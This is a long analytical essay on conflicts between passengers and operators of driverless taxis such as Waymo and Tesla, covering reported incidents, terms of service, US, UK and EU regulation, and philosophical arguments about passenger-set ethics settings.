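Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco in January 2026 when a man began screaming at their Waymo. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to Griffith in *The New York Times*. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked.

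The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders started cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. San Francisco police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

The passengers wanted to escape, but Waymo put more weight on not hitting the man outside. Its software kept the car still because he was close, and its staff then declined to intervene. Even if the staff had agreed to help, the car might not have moved, since the driving system would probably have rejected any path that would hit him.

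Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokesperson, called the incident very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said that support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders. She also said the technology could make roads safer. She did not explain the rule itself, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A car that moves off with someone against the bumper can easily pull that person under a wheel. The remote assistant, watching through cameras, needs time to judge the scene and respond, and by then the man may have stepped in front of the car again. The driving system could check once more before moving, but if he had, it would stop for the same reason as before.

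Staff would also have to decide who counts as an attacker. People stand in front of driverless cars because they are drunk or curious, or think it is funny, and a frightened passenger may mistake them for attackers. If a phone call could get the car to push through, an impatient passenger might call about someone who was merely in the way.

However, anyone who learns that a car always stops for people can trap it and its passengers by standing in its way. Griffith observes that a taxi driver would have driven away, and the chance of that probably deters some people from trying.

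A second attack in San Francisco casts doubt on the protection locked doors give. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) describes how two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson on 9 May. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. While the men smashed its windows and climbed on top, remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy, and said he had feared the men would kill him. The entry relies on a single newspaper report, but if that report is right, the assurance Fulop received in January would have been wrong in Watson's case.

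Some passengers who were harassed in driverless cars still saw advantages in having no driver. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and that he felt reassured because the car's cameras were recording. In 2024, two men harassed Amina Green while her car waited for them to move. She said she had felt like "a sitting duck", but she still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where some drivers had made her uncomfortable.

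A rule hierarchy can give the car options between waiting and running a person over. If "don't hit a person" ranks first and "get the passengers away from an attack" ranks second, the car can reverse, or turn across a solid line, whenever it has a clear path. Waymo's staff apparently applied a stricter rule, under which they would not move the car if a person was standing nearby. The hierarchy might not have helped Fulop much, because with one man circling the car, a clear path may last only a second or two, and with several attackers there may never be one.

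Waymo does warn riders on a help page about emergencies that the car may remain stationary until police arrive, and it tells anyone who feels threatened to call 911 immediately. Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless Waymo changed its policy.

### A destination inside a restricted area

In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Sam Schwartz and his wife stalled about three-tenths of a mile from their San Francisco hotel. Schwartz had written a book about self-driving cars and had come to the city to ride in them. In Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026), he describes a call in which a Waymo employee blamed a "huge blockage" and suggested another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft".

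Waymo's spokesperson later gave a different reason, saying the car stopped because the company had restricted the area after its operations team "learned of planned protest activity". The spokesperson didn't respond when asked which protest. The couple walked to the hotel, although Schwartz's wife is disabled and has trouble walking long distances. Waymo refunded the fare.

The restriction was Waymo's own decision and did not apply to other taxis. An Uber driver was free to take the couple to the door, which is presumably why the employee suggested one. Schwartz could not have known about Waymo's decision from the call, and he might reasonably have thought that the street was closed.

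Waymo reserves broad discretion over such decisions. In its January 2026 filing with California's passenger-service regulator, Waymo says it may adjust the areas where some or all of its cars operate "at various times". It also mentions a new tool that lets support staff arrange a replacement Waymo when something interrupts a trip. In Schwartz's case, the restriction would probably have stopped the replacement car in the same place.

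The company has good reason to keep its cars away from some protests. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) describes the damage in Los Angeles that June, where a protester was photographed kicking a burning car. A restriction may protect both riders and the company's property, since such a crowd puts both at risk. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered in San Francisco.

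Other transport services have made different decisions about when to suspend service. Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* points out that during an earlier wave of protests, Waymo suspended service in large parts of downtown San Francisco and the Mission district, while the BART rail system kept its 24th Street Mission station open close to one of the protests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a crowd can surround a taxi at the kerb more easily than a train underground.

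What an operator should do also depends on when a restriction takes effect. If Waymo imposed this one before Schwartz booked, the app should have refused the trip or offered a drop-off outside the area, and he could have chosen another service at the start. If Waymo imposed it during the ride, staff could have let cars that were nearly there finish their trips, provided the streets were still quiet. A refund doesn't spare a passenger the walk, which would be worse for someone who had been counting on the hotel's restroom.

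### Boys on the window ledges

One Friday evening in June 2026, Rojia Shahsavani saw three boys sitting on the open window ledges of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica, taking selfies. She guessed that two were between 12 and 14 and the third was closer to 10. She pulled alongside and told them to sit down, but they ignored her, and she then called Waymo.

In the Los Angeles Times article *Kids sit in windows as Waymo travels through Westside*, Shahsavani says the agent told her that Waymo could stop the car if it determined there was a threat, and that several cameras could monitor the situation. The car kept going, and each time she asked, she said, the agent replied that this was "not the right place to stop the car". Traffic was moving at 30 to 35 mph and sped up as the road widened to four lanes. She followed until the Waymo turned off with the boys still outside. The company did not reply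 to the newspaper, so the article does not include its account.

The passengers got what they wanted, although nobody at Waymo had approved of what they were doing. The staff's reasoning could have been sound at any moment. Shahsavani had first seen the car in the left-hand lane, where stopping might have caused a rear-end collision, and the braking alone could have thrown a child off a ledge.

But staff can use the same reasoning at every junction. If they always compare stopping here with stopping somewhere slightly better, they may never stop the car. They should compare the danger of stopping now with the total danger of driving on and stopping later. That total grew as the traffic got faster, so an awkward stop on a slower street could well have been safer.

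### Sleeping riders and emergency calls

A sleeping passenger mostly wants to be left alone. In Los Angeles, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a birthday party. Nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. According to the Los Angeles Times, a remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers before calling 911.

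The assistant was probably following company protocol. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers have to assume the worst and treat the call as a possible heart attack.

Only about 3% of Austin's 99 calls ended with a trip to hospital, so crews there attended roughly 32 people who didn't need to go for every one who did. The protocol is justified if reaching one seriously ill passenger in time is worth more than 32 wasted trips. Reaching someone with a real heart attack surely is, but some of the 3% may have had much less serious problems.

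When Waymo gets help for its passenger, the city supplies the crew, and someone elsewhere may wait longer for an ambulance. Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin's emergency medical service, told the city council that the calls were "very resource-heavy". Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, a figure San Francisco had not released. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that a company has little incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

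Waymo could send its own roadside staff to wake passengers. That would spare ambulance crews the trip, but a passenger who had stopped breathing might die before the staff arrived.

Closer monitoring could reduce false alarms. Waymo's support staff can view video from inside the car to check that it is clean, or when they detect unusual activity or a broken rule. A camera clear enough to show a sleeping passenger's breathing would give staff a reason not to call 911, but it would also give them a more intimate view of every other passenger. Existing monitoring has already helped a passenger who was giving birth in San Francisco in December 2025. The car detected "unusual activity", and the remote assistant contacted 911.

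Kasendar didn't resent being woken and said the experience made him more likely to ride with Waymo. He paid only the original $8 fare, though he had occupied the car for an extra hour.

### A driving error on the freeway

The disputes above arose from rules Waymo applied on purpose, but Elliot Slade's ride on Highway 101 in May 2026 went wrong because the car made a mistake he couldn't correct. Slade says that about five minutes into the trip, the car reached a construction zone, tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that the car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

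Slade and the company presumably both wanted the car to stay out of the construction zone. But Slade could see the cones and had no way to use that knowledge. A pull-over request might not have helped, because the car would have chosen where to stop based on the same faulty reading of the road. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* (2026) mentions that a remote operator reportedly intervened but does not describe what that person did.

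Staff have had trouble with much simpler errors. When the Waymo taxi drove in circles, the agent told the passenger to open his app and seemed to struggle to stop the car herself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo says he missed his flight* (2025).

Waymo suspended all freeway trips in May and then recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars. Some cars had failed to identify construction zones, and others had pulled into active ones to avoid other hazards, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The second group may have correctly detected one hazard and then driven into a worse one. Federal records list seven construction-zone cases on Bay Area roads in a single day.

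Waymo resumed freeway trips in Phoenix on 29 July 2026, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow. A company spokesperson said freeway trips would return to the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Waymo said it had improved how its cars recognise construction scenes and choose routes around them. It tested the changes itself, in simulation and elsewhere, and promised to monitor the return closely.

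For about ten weeks, nobody could take a Waymo on the freeway, including riders who would have accepted some risk for a faster trip. Slade had no control over the car while he was in it, but after Waymo acknowledged the fault, it changed the software and the routes for every passenger.

### Where the operator's business comes in

An operator earns money by keeping its cars busy, but a passenger may want one to wait. In the best-documented example of this conflict, Waymo sends the car away during a planned stop and limits the stop to 30 minutes for efficiency.

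Based on Waymo's own figures, holding a car for 30 minutes would use up roughly 40% of the time that the fleet spends per ride. In February 2026, the company had about 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. That is an average of 19 rides a day for each vehicle, or one every 76 minutes, including charging, cleaning and quiet periods. A held car matters more at rush hour, when other riders are waiting.

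For a 3-minute restroom stop, however, both Waymo and the passenger can be better off if the first car waits. Suppose the replacement car would have to drive empty for 5 minutes to reach the café. Waymo would then use 5 minutes of one car's time to save 3 minutes of another's, and the passenger would have to wait as well.

There are still reasons for the car to leave. It may not be able to wait legally at that kerb, another customer may be nearby, and people often take longer than they expect. But Waymo already lets a car wait for 5 minutes when the rider stays inside. It could extend this to riders who get out, which would be enough for many restroom stops, and charge for the time.

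There is less evidence on route choice. Waymo riders have to join an "interest list" and receive approval before they can use freeways. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo may still send approved riders another way "for reasons known ahead of time", such as heavy traffic. Riders can check the route and estimated arrival time before they book.

An operator could use this discretion to favour routes that end near a charger or a busy pickup area. A passenger would find it hard to tell such a route from one that avoids traffic. But an operator that fixes the price before the ride also has a commercial reason to be quick, because a longer route earns it nothing extra and delays the car's next pickup. A taxi driver with a running meter has the opposite incentive.

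A company might also prefer to drop passengers at a corner its car can leave quickly, even if they then have to walk. Waymo's stated criteria for stopping places don't include the fleet's convenience, but they can favour the same places, because a kerb that is easy to leave helps both traffic and the car's next pickup. Riders can change the drop-off point, but only to another place that Waymo will accept.

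None of the disputes described here involved advertising or a sponsored destination. For now, people only fear that an operator could introduce them, and even a patent on the idea would show only that a company had thought of it. The fear is still worth taking seriously because the software change would be small and hard to notice.

The earlier choice between a café and a library shows how it could work. The café had a penalty of $8+3u$ and the library $1+10u$, where $u$ is the passenger's urgency. An honest system suggests the café when $u$ is above 1. If the café pays for customers, the operator could subtract an amount $s$ from its penalty. The system would then suggest the café whenever

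$$8 + 3u - s < 1 + 10u, \qquad \text{that is, when } u > \frac{7-s}{7}.$$

With $s = 4$, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.43. A patient passenger with $u=0.5$ would now go to the café and end up 3.5 minutes worse off by their own standards. An urgent passenger with $u=2$ would have gone there anyway. Neither would see anything odd, since the café is nearby and has a restroom. Someone could detect the payment's effect only by comparing many suggestions with and without it, or if the operator labeled paid suggestions.

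### Who decided, and how often it happens

The table lists the main documented conflicts.

| What the passenger wanted | What stood against it | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To escape an attacker (January 2026) | Not hitting a person near the car | Driving system and Waymo's staff | The car stayed for about six minutes, until the man moved away |
| To escape two attackers (May 2026) | Not hitting a person near the car | Driving system and remote support | The car stayed while the men smashed its windows |
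| To reach a hotel | A restriction over a planned protest | Waymo's operations team | The ride ended three-tenths of a mile short, with a refund |
| To sit on the window ledges | The safety of the boys and other road users | Waymo's staff | The car kept going |
| To sleep | A duty to check on an unresponsive rider | Remote staff, probably under company protocol | Firefighters woke the rider |
| To get out of a construction zone | The driving system's error | Driving system, then Waymo | The car left by an exit; Waymo later suspended freeway trips and recalled the software |
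| To keep the car during a long stop | Other customers' use of the car | Waymo's rules | The car leaves, and another completes the trip |

These cases can't show how often passengers and operators come into conflict. Axios counts complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos in Austin since July 2024, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of trips in the city, and the total includes incidents that had nothing to do with what a passenger wanted. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, so its spokesperson could be right that attacks are rare.

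The companies have the records needed to answer the question, but all seven refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Driverless taxi companies also don't publicly report how many riders fall asleep or have emergencies.

News coverage also favours frightening rides, especially those with video. If a passenger needs a restroom, can't find a good way to ask for one and waits until the end of the trip, they probably won't call a reporter. They may not call Waymo either, in which case the conflict would be missing from its records too.

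## Who has authority in law and contract

A passenger in a New York taxi has a legal right to choose the route. New York City requires every taxi owner to post a list of passengers' rights in the back of the car, and the list must include the right to "direct the route taken". The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Yellow Taxi Passenger Bill of Rights* lets riders choose the most direct route or "the route of your choice", and they don't have to give a reason. Neither text mentions stops, but a passenger who needs a restroom can at least direct the taxi to a café, then pay and get out there.

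### What remains of the right without a driver

New York's list deals with all three kinds of wish. Riders can ask for any destination in the city, in Westchester or Nassau counties, or at Newark Airport. They have much less say over how the driver drives. They are entitled to a safe and courteous driver and can have the heat or radio adjusted, but they have no right to a faster or gentler ride. They are also entitled to a driver who obeys all traffic laws, so ordering the driver into a bus lane conflicts with that right.

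Some English passengers have similar rights. According to Lichfield District Council's *Your rights as a passenger*, a taxi driver must follow any instructions the passenger gives, "such as the route", and must take the shortest route. These duties conflict if the passenger asks for a longer route. The passenger's choice presumably takes precedence, since the shortest-route rule exists to save the passenger money.

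These duties fall on the driver, and a New York rider who feels wronged files a complaint about the driver. A driverless taxi has nobody to take the instruction or answer the complaint. A city could put the same duty on the operator, for instance by requiring the app to offer a choice of routes, but it would need a new rule. New York's list applies to taxicabs, and a car that people can hail only through a company's app may not count as one.

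Waymo provides part of the old protection voluntarily. In August 2023, it told San Francisco riders that it bases the price on the most direct route and doesn't change it if the car goes another way. So riders don't pay for a detour they didn't ask for, which was probably one of the main worries behind the taxi rule. They can also save their preferred cabin temperature and legroom for later trips. But a rider who gets carsick on a winding road, or who wants to avoid a street where something bad once happened, can't choose a different road as a New York taxi passenger can.

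The right to reach any destination is less well protected. Waymo tells parents that its autonomous driver never "refuses a trip", but the company itself can refuse one. Its terms of service allow it to suspend service in any area and to set a minimum or maximum distance for a ride.

### What the contracts let a rider demand

The fullest statement of a rider's position is in Waymo's October 2023 terms of service (Waymo, 2023). Waymo has changed the terms since then (its page on teenagers refers riders to sections 27 and 28, which the 2023 version doesn't have), so some details below may be out of date. The 2023 terms let Waymo suspend or end a person's right to use the service at any time, without notice and "in our sole discretion", and its current rider rules repeat this.

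The 2023 terms allow riders to use the "Pull over" button only "when needing to exit our car before the intended destination". Needing a restroom clearly qualifies, but pressing the button to make the car wait, to see how it reacts, or to get a better parking spot would break the contract.

In return, Waymo promises very little about the journey. It warns that passengers "may not always be delivered to their intended destinations" and that its cars are not designed for emergencies, such as taking someone to hospital. Riders also accept that the system may work erratically. Waymo does commit to not changing the price after booking, unless the rider changes the trip.

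Waymo's 2023 terms cap its liability at the price of the ride and exclude the cost of substitute transport. If a rider pays $20 for a trip, the car stops well short, and another taxi costs $35 for the rest of the way, the rider could recover at most the $20. Sam Schwartz got a refund when his car stopped short of his hotel, and terms like these would probably have given him nothing more.

The cap does not cover injuries that result from Waymo's negligence or from a defect in its service. This exception may not help a rider who is attacked by a stranger, because Waymo accepts no liability to the extent that a third party caused the injury. Riders also release the company from claims over third parties' actions. If a man smashes the window of a car that staff have declined to move, both his attack and the company's decision contribute to the rider's injury. Someone would have to divide the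 blame between them and decide how much of the release is valid, since it applies only as far as the law permits.

That person would usually be a private arbitrator. Riders who accept the 2023 terms give up jury trials and class actions unless they opt out by email within 30 days. Filing can cost them up to $250, so a rider who wants a $20 fare back would do better in small claims court, which the terms allow. The arbitration is confidential, so if an arbitrator ruled that Waymo was negligent to leave a car where it was during an attack, the next passenger in the same position might never hear about it.

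Invited riders can pay a monthly fee for Waymo's Premier membership, which offers priority pickups. This might shorten the wait for a second car after a restroom stop. None of the benefits Waymo announced affects how the car drives or where it can stop.

### Tesla's two sets of rules

Tesla told users in a notice that robotaxi trips in California would have a safety driver and that trips elsewhere were "conducted autonomously", according to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025).

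Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* applies to rides with a safety driver. Tesla may change or cancel a ride "in its discretion", for example because of the weather. Like Waymo, Tesla doesn't guarantee arrival or offer the service for emergencies. It caps its liability at the price of the ride or $100, whichever is greater, which is slightly more generous than Waymo's cap, but it also refuses to pay for substitute transport.

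These cars look much more like ordinary taxis than a Waymo does, and they have a driver who could stop at a café. But the terms give passengers no right to direct the driver, and the rider rules include a request not to distract them. A driver would probably still agree to a polite request for a restroom stop, but a passenger whose driver refused would have no contractual right to one.

For driverless rides, Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* bans passengers from sitting in the front-left seat and from trying to take control with the steering wheel or pedals. If a Tesla with a steering wheel heads into a construction zone, a passenger who grabs the wheel is breaking the rules, even if doing so prevents a crash. Waymo has the same ban. The ban is reasonable because an untrained or drunk passenger who takes over at speed is likely to make things worse.

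Tesla may also cut off riders who post social media content that shows a violation of its rules or misuse of the car. The passenger who grabbed the wheel and then posted the video would have given Tesla two grounds for suspending the account. Much of what the public knows about disputes in driverless cars comes from passengers' videos, so such a rule could discourage some riders from publishing useful evidence.

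The clearest promise to passengers is on Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, where the company commits to ensuring that riders "always have the ability to request the ride to pull over or stop". The promise covers only the ability to make the request, and Tesla still decides how and where the car responds.

### Account holders, guests and parents

Both companies require the person who booked the ride to be in the car for the whole trip. This prevents an account holder at home from redirecting the car against the passenger's wishes. It also means that a woman can't book a ride for her elderly father and manage the app for him while he travels alone.

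Under Waymo's 2023 terms, the account holder is "fully responsible" for what guests do or fail to do, and guests accept the terms by riding. If a guest presses "Pull over" on the in-car screen as a joke, Waymo can hold the account holder responsible, even though the account holder didn't make the decision and may not have noticed in time to cancel it. The account holder can't block guests from using that control. This is the right arrangement for safety, since a guest who feels ill or threatened shouldn't need anyone's permission to get out.

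Teenagers are the exception to the rule about being present. People aged 13 to 17 whose Waymo account is linked to a parent's or guardian's can ride without an adult in Phoenix, Nashville, San Antonio, Dallas, Houston, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. They may bring guests who are at least 13. In Waymo's other cities, they need an adult with them.

A parent approves the teenager's Waymo account and gets a receipt for every trip and fee, but the teenager decides whether the parent can follow the trip live. TribLive contrasts this with Uber, which automatically notifies parents when a teenager hails a ride. Waymo describes no way for a parent to approve a destination, change the route or stop the car. A 13-year-old who needs a restroom can therefore add a stop without asking anyone, and the parent may learn of it only from the extra fee on the receipt.

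If Waymo's staff judge that something has gone wrong, they can bring a parent into a three-way call. A parent who thinks their child has gone to the wrong part of town can phone the child but has no direct control over the vehicle.

Some parents of younger riders understandably want stronger controls. But a teenager who knows that a parent is watching every trip may accept a lift home from a party with a drunk friend instead of calling a Waymo. Optional sharing makes that a little less likely. Waymo hasn't published how often teenagers turn sharing on, which would help show whether the option protects them.

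In California, account holders must be at least 18, and anyone younger must ride with one. Some families ignore this rule. A mother in San Francisco told a reporter that her 14-year-old daughter hails a Waymo about once a week, according to Mass Transit's *CA*. She asked not to be named because she feared Waymo would close her account. The ban may leave such riders worse off than teenagers in Phoenix. A girl who is breaking the rules has a reason not to call support when she needs help, and staff who believe she is an adult won't think to phone her mother.

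### What California approves

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves Waymo's operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission approves its passenger service. The commission also requires a passenger safety plan, and a company must submit a new version before changing its operations in a way that would materially affect the plan. Waymo submitted one in January 2026 to add the Ojai vehicle and more of the state to its service. Anyone could object within 20 days, and the new plan takes effect only when the commission's staff approve it in writing. They had approved the previous version in May 2025.

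The plan contains Waymo's commitments on stopping and on contact with staff, including the "Pull over" button and round-the-clock support. The January version added ways for riders to report an urgent need for help through a prompt and to honk the horn when someone outside is threatening the car. The horn is one of the few ways a passenger can control how a Waymo acts toward the people around it.

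Waymo also records every contact with support and sorts the records by subject, under the commission's record-keeping rules. The company should therefore be able to count how many riders have asked for help with an unplanned stop. A regulator that wanted to know whether people can get to a restroom in time could start with that count.

A plan like this gives riders less authority than a New York taxi passenger has. Waymo wrote it, and it mostly describes what the company does. It gives 60 seconds as the typical time to answer a support call, but doesn't entitle riders to an answer within that time. The commission can put pressure on Waymo through the company's permit, but a rider can't use the plan to change the car's route.

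The domain the DMV approved includes freeways, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours, in rain and fog but not in widespread snow or ice. A petrol station with a restroom would normally be inside it. So when a Waymo in its approved territory won't go somewhere an ordinary taxi would, the limit is probably the company's own. The ban on drive-throughs, for example, seems to be Waymo's choice and not the state's.

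Waymo also runs some cars with trained drivers, who may take over to support safety, compliance with traffic law or "community values". The last term is vague, but under it an employee in the car may overrule the software because its behaviour seems inconsiderate. When the driver's seat is empty, nobody in the car has that authority.

Waymo identifies the traffic laws that apply in each place and builds them into the system before its cars drive there. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In a Tesla with a safety driver, the driver would get the ticket. In either car, a passenger who asks to use the bus lane is asking someone else to take the legal risk, but a human driver can decide that the passenger looks ill enough to justify it.

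### How a recall can remove a driving style

In the United States, states mostly regulate drivers and taxi services, while the federal government regulates vehicle safety. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate a suspected defect and press the manufacturer to recall the affected cars. A recall for a software fault can be an over-the-air update, which may change how the owner's car drives.

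Tesla's 2022 recall removed a rolling-stop feature that owners had chosen. Drivers testing the company's Full Self-Driving software could pick from three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. In Assertive, the car followed more closely, changed lanes more often and might perform rolling stops. It could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

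Tesla's software included an option that let cars roll through fairly quiet junctions without a full stop, although the law requires one. Many human drivers do the same at empty junctions. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall about 54,000 cars and turned the feature off by software update. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops.

The Assertive profile had combined a driving style with breaking the law at stop signs. The recall removed only the lawbreaking, so owners could still choose an assertive style. Ranking traffic law above driving style in the car's rules would have produced the same result without a recall.

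In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry", the next most aggressive setting. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic law. That month, the agency also opened a wider investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

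An enquiry is much weaker than a recall. A setting that told the car to run stop signs was easy to identify as a problem because its description included the violation. It is harder to call a setting a defect when it makes a car drive faster and more aggressively, especially if a supervising driver can slow the car down. A Cybercab has no such driver, so if Tesla offered "Mad Max" to its passengers, the responsibility that NHTSA assigned to the person behind the wheel would have to go to somebody else, most obviously Tesla.

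Recalls also come late. Tesla introduced rolling stops in October 2020 and withdrew them more than a year later, and Waymo's 2026 recall over freeway construction zones came after problems during rides. The British and European systems rely more on approving cars before they carry anyone.

### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

To be authorised under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is looser than the New York taxi passenger's right to a driver who obeys all traffic laws, and it gives a car some leeway to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Ministers and regulators decide how much leeway the car has, and a passenger in a hurry can't increase it.

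The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. Ministers must write them so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company could not defend a dangerously fast setting by showing that many drivers, or many of its own customers, like to drive that way.

A company that obtains authorisation for a vehicle is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a person in the car has to be ready to take over, the Act generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drove itself. If no such person is needed, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act doesn't give passengers a general right to stop the car or direct its route, so any such right would have to come from regulations or permit conditions.

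Permits could also take away passengers' rights. The Act lets the authorities permit automated passenger services, and a service with a permit falls outside the ordinary law on taxis, private hire vehicles and buses. In Lichfield, where a human driver must follow a passenger's instructions about the route, a passenger in a driverless car might therefore have no right to give them. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

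The European Union comes closest to giving passengers a legal right to stop the vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to give occupants a way to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings the vehicle to a halt. The driving system must also comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. As adopted in 2022, the regulation applied to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

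This is a right to make the vehicle pull over, so for someone who needs a restroom it has the same drawbacks as Waymo's button. The regulation also covers vehicle approval and manufacturers' duties. National law still determines where such vehicles may run and who pays or faces prosecution when one breaks a traffic rule.

The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations for many countries has been preparing rules for automated driving systems, and one of its working parties approved a draft in January 2026. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer must present and assessors then check. Rules of this kind are better suited to establishing whether a car is safe enough to sell than to deciding whether a passenger may choose the scenic route.

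### Who may set, limit or override each wish

The table brings these layers together for the United States, where most of the services described here operate.

| Kind of wish | What the person in the car can set | What the company can limit | What public authorities can limit or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go and stop | Taxi rider: the destination and an early end to the ride, plus added stops with Waymo. Supervising owner: the whole route, by taking the wheel | Service area, waiting time, number of stops and the choice of route; it can also end the ride or close the account | The California DMV approves the operating domain; emergency officials can clear an area |
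| How to drive | Taxi rider: nothing. Supervising owner: one of the developer's profiles | Which profiles exist, and what each one does | NHTSA can investigate a profile and press for a recall |
| What risk or lawbreaking to accept | Taxi rider: nothing. Supervising owner: can override the car, but answers for the result | Whether the software ever breaks a rule | Police can cite the driver or, in California, the company; a recall can remove the behaviour from every car |

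## Who should decide: the passenger or a common rule

Riders in driverless taxis have no say in how much risk the car takes, and owners can choose only from the settings a developer offers. Some philosophers think passengers deserve more control, while others want the state to impose one setting on every car. Both sides have argued mostly about crashes in which someone is bound to die. But their disagreement about how much a passenger may decide when the choice also burdens other people matters on ordinary trips too, such as when a passenger asks for a restroom stop.

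### The case for the passenger

Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, argued for passenger choice in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). He imagined a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child tripped in front of it. The car could either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

Millar thinks this problem has no correct answer. A designer who picks an answer for every car is therefore making a deeply personal decision on someone else's behalf. In medicine, this is called paternalism and is generally forbidden. A doctor may recommend chemotherapy, but the patient decides whether to have it. In later work, Millar described such technology as a "moral proxy", something that carries out a moral choice for a person. If the designer makes the choice, the car is the designer's proxy, even though the passenger's life is at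 stake and the passenger never authorized the designer to make it.

A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, but the passenger in the tunnel also decides whether the child lives, which weakens the comparison with medicine. Millar's argument therefore works well for an elderly passenger who would rather die than hit a child, but much less well for a passenger who wants the car to hit the child. The second kind may be more common. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. A passenger who chooses self-sacrifice may also endanger other people in the car.

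Millar says designers should weigh personal autonomy against how serious the question is, and that some preferences won't be serious enough to need the passenger's input.

### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) worked out how a passenger's choice could operate in practice and in law. The passenger sets a knob that, in its simplest form, has three positions. "Altruistic" puts other people's lives first, "egoistic" puts the passengers' lives first, and "impartial" counts everyone equally.

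| The car's options | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Stay on course and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill the passenger | Swerve | A preset default or a random choice | Stay |
| Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill the passenger | Swerve | Swerve | Stay |

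The knob makes no difference in the top row because the passenger is safe either way, so the car simply minimises deaths.

Real cars can only estimate what will happen, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets $1-x$. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p$ and staying on course would kill the third party with probability $q$, the car swerves when

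$$x\,p < (1-x)\,q$$

Suppose a passenger sets $x$ to 0.6, valuing their own life at 1.5 times a stranger's. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, swerving scores 0.30 and staying scores 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If $q$ falls to 0.7, staying scores 0.28 and the car stays, although an impartial car would still swerve.

The knob would also change who is legally responsible for the result. A driver who hits a pedestrian to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence that roughly covers someone who does proportionate harm to escape a serious danger they didn't cause. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance isn't in danger, so it is doubtful that the defence would apply. The knob returns the choice to the passenger, whose life is at risk, and Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence may apply again. The passenger could still have to pay compensation,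 and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

The necessity defense requires a present danger, but a passenger turning a knob in the driveway isn't in danger yet. Contissa and colleagues reply that the passenger anticipates the danger when choosing, but a court might not accept this.

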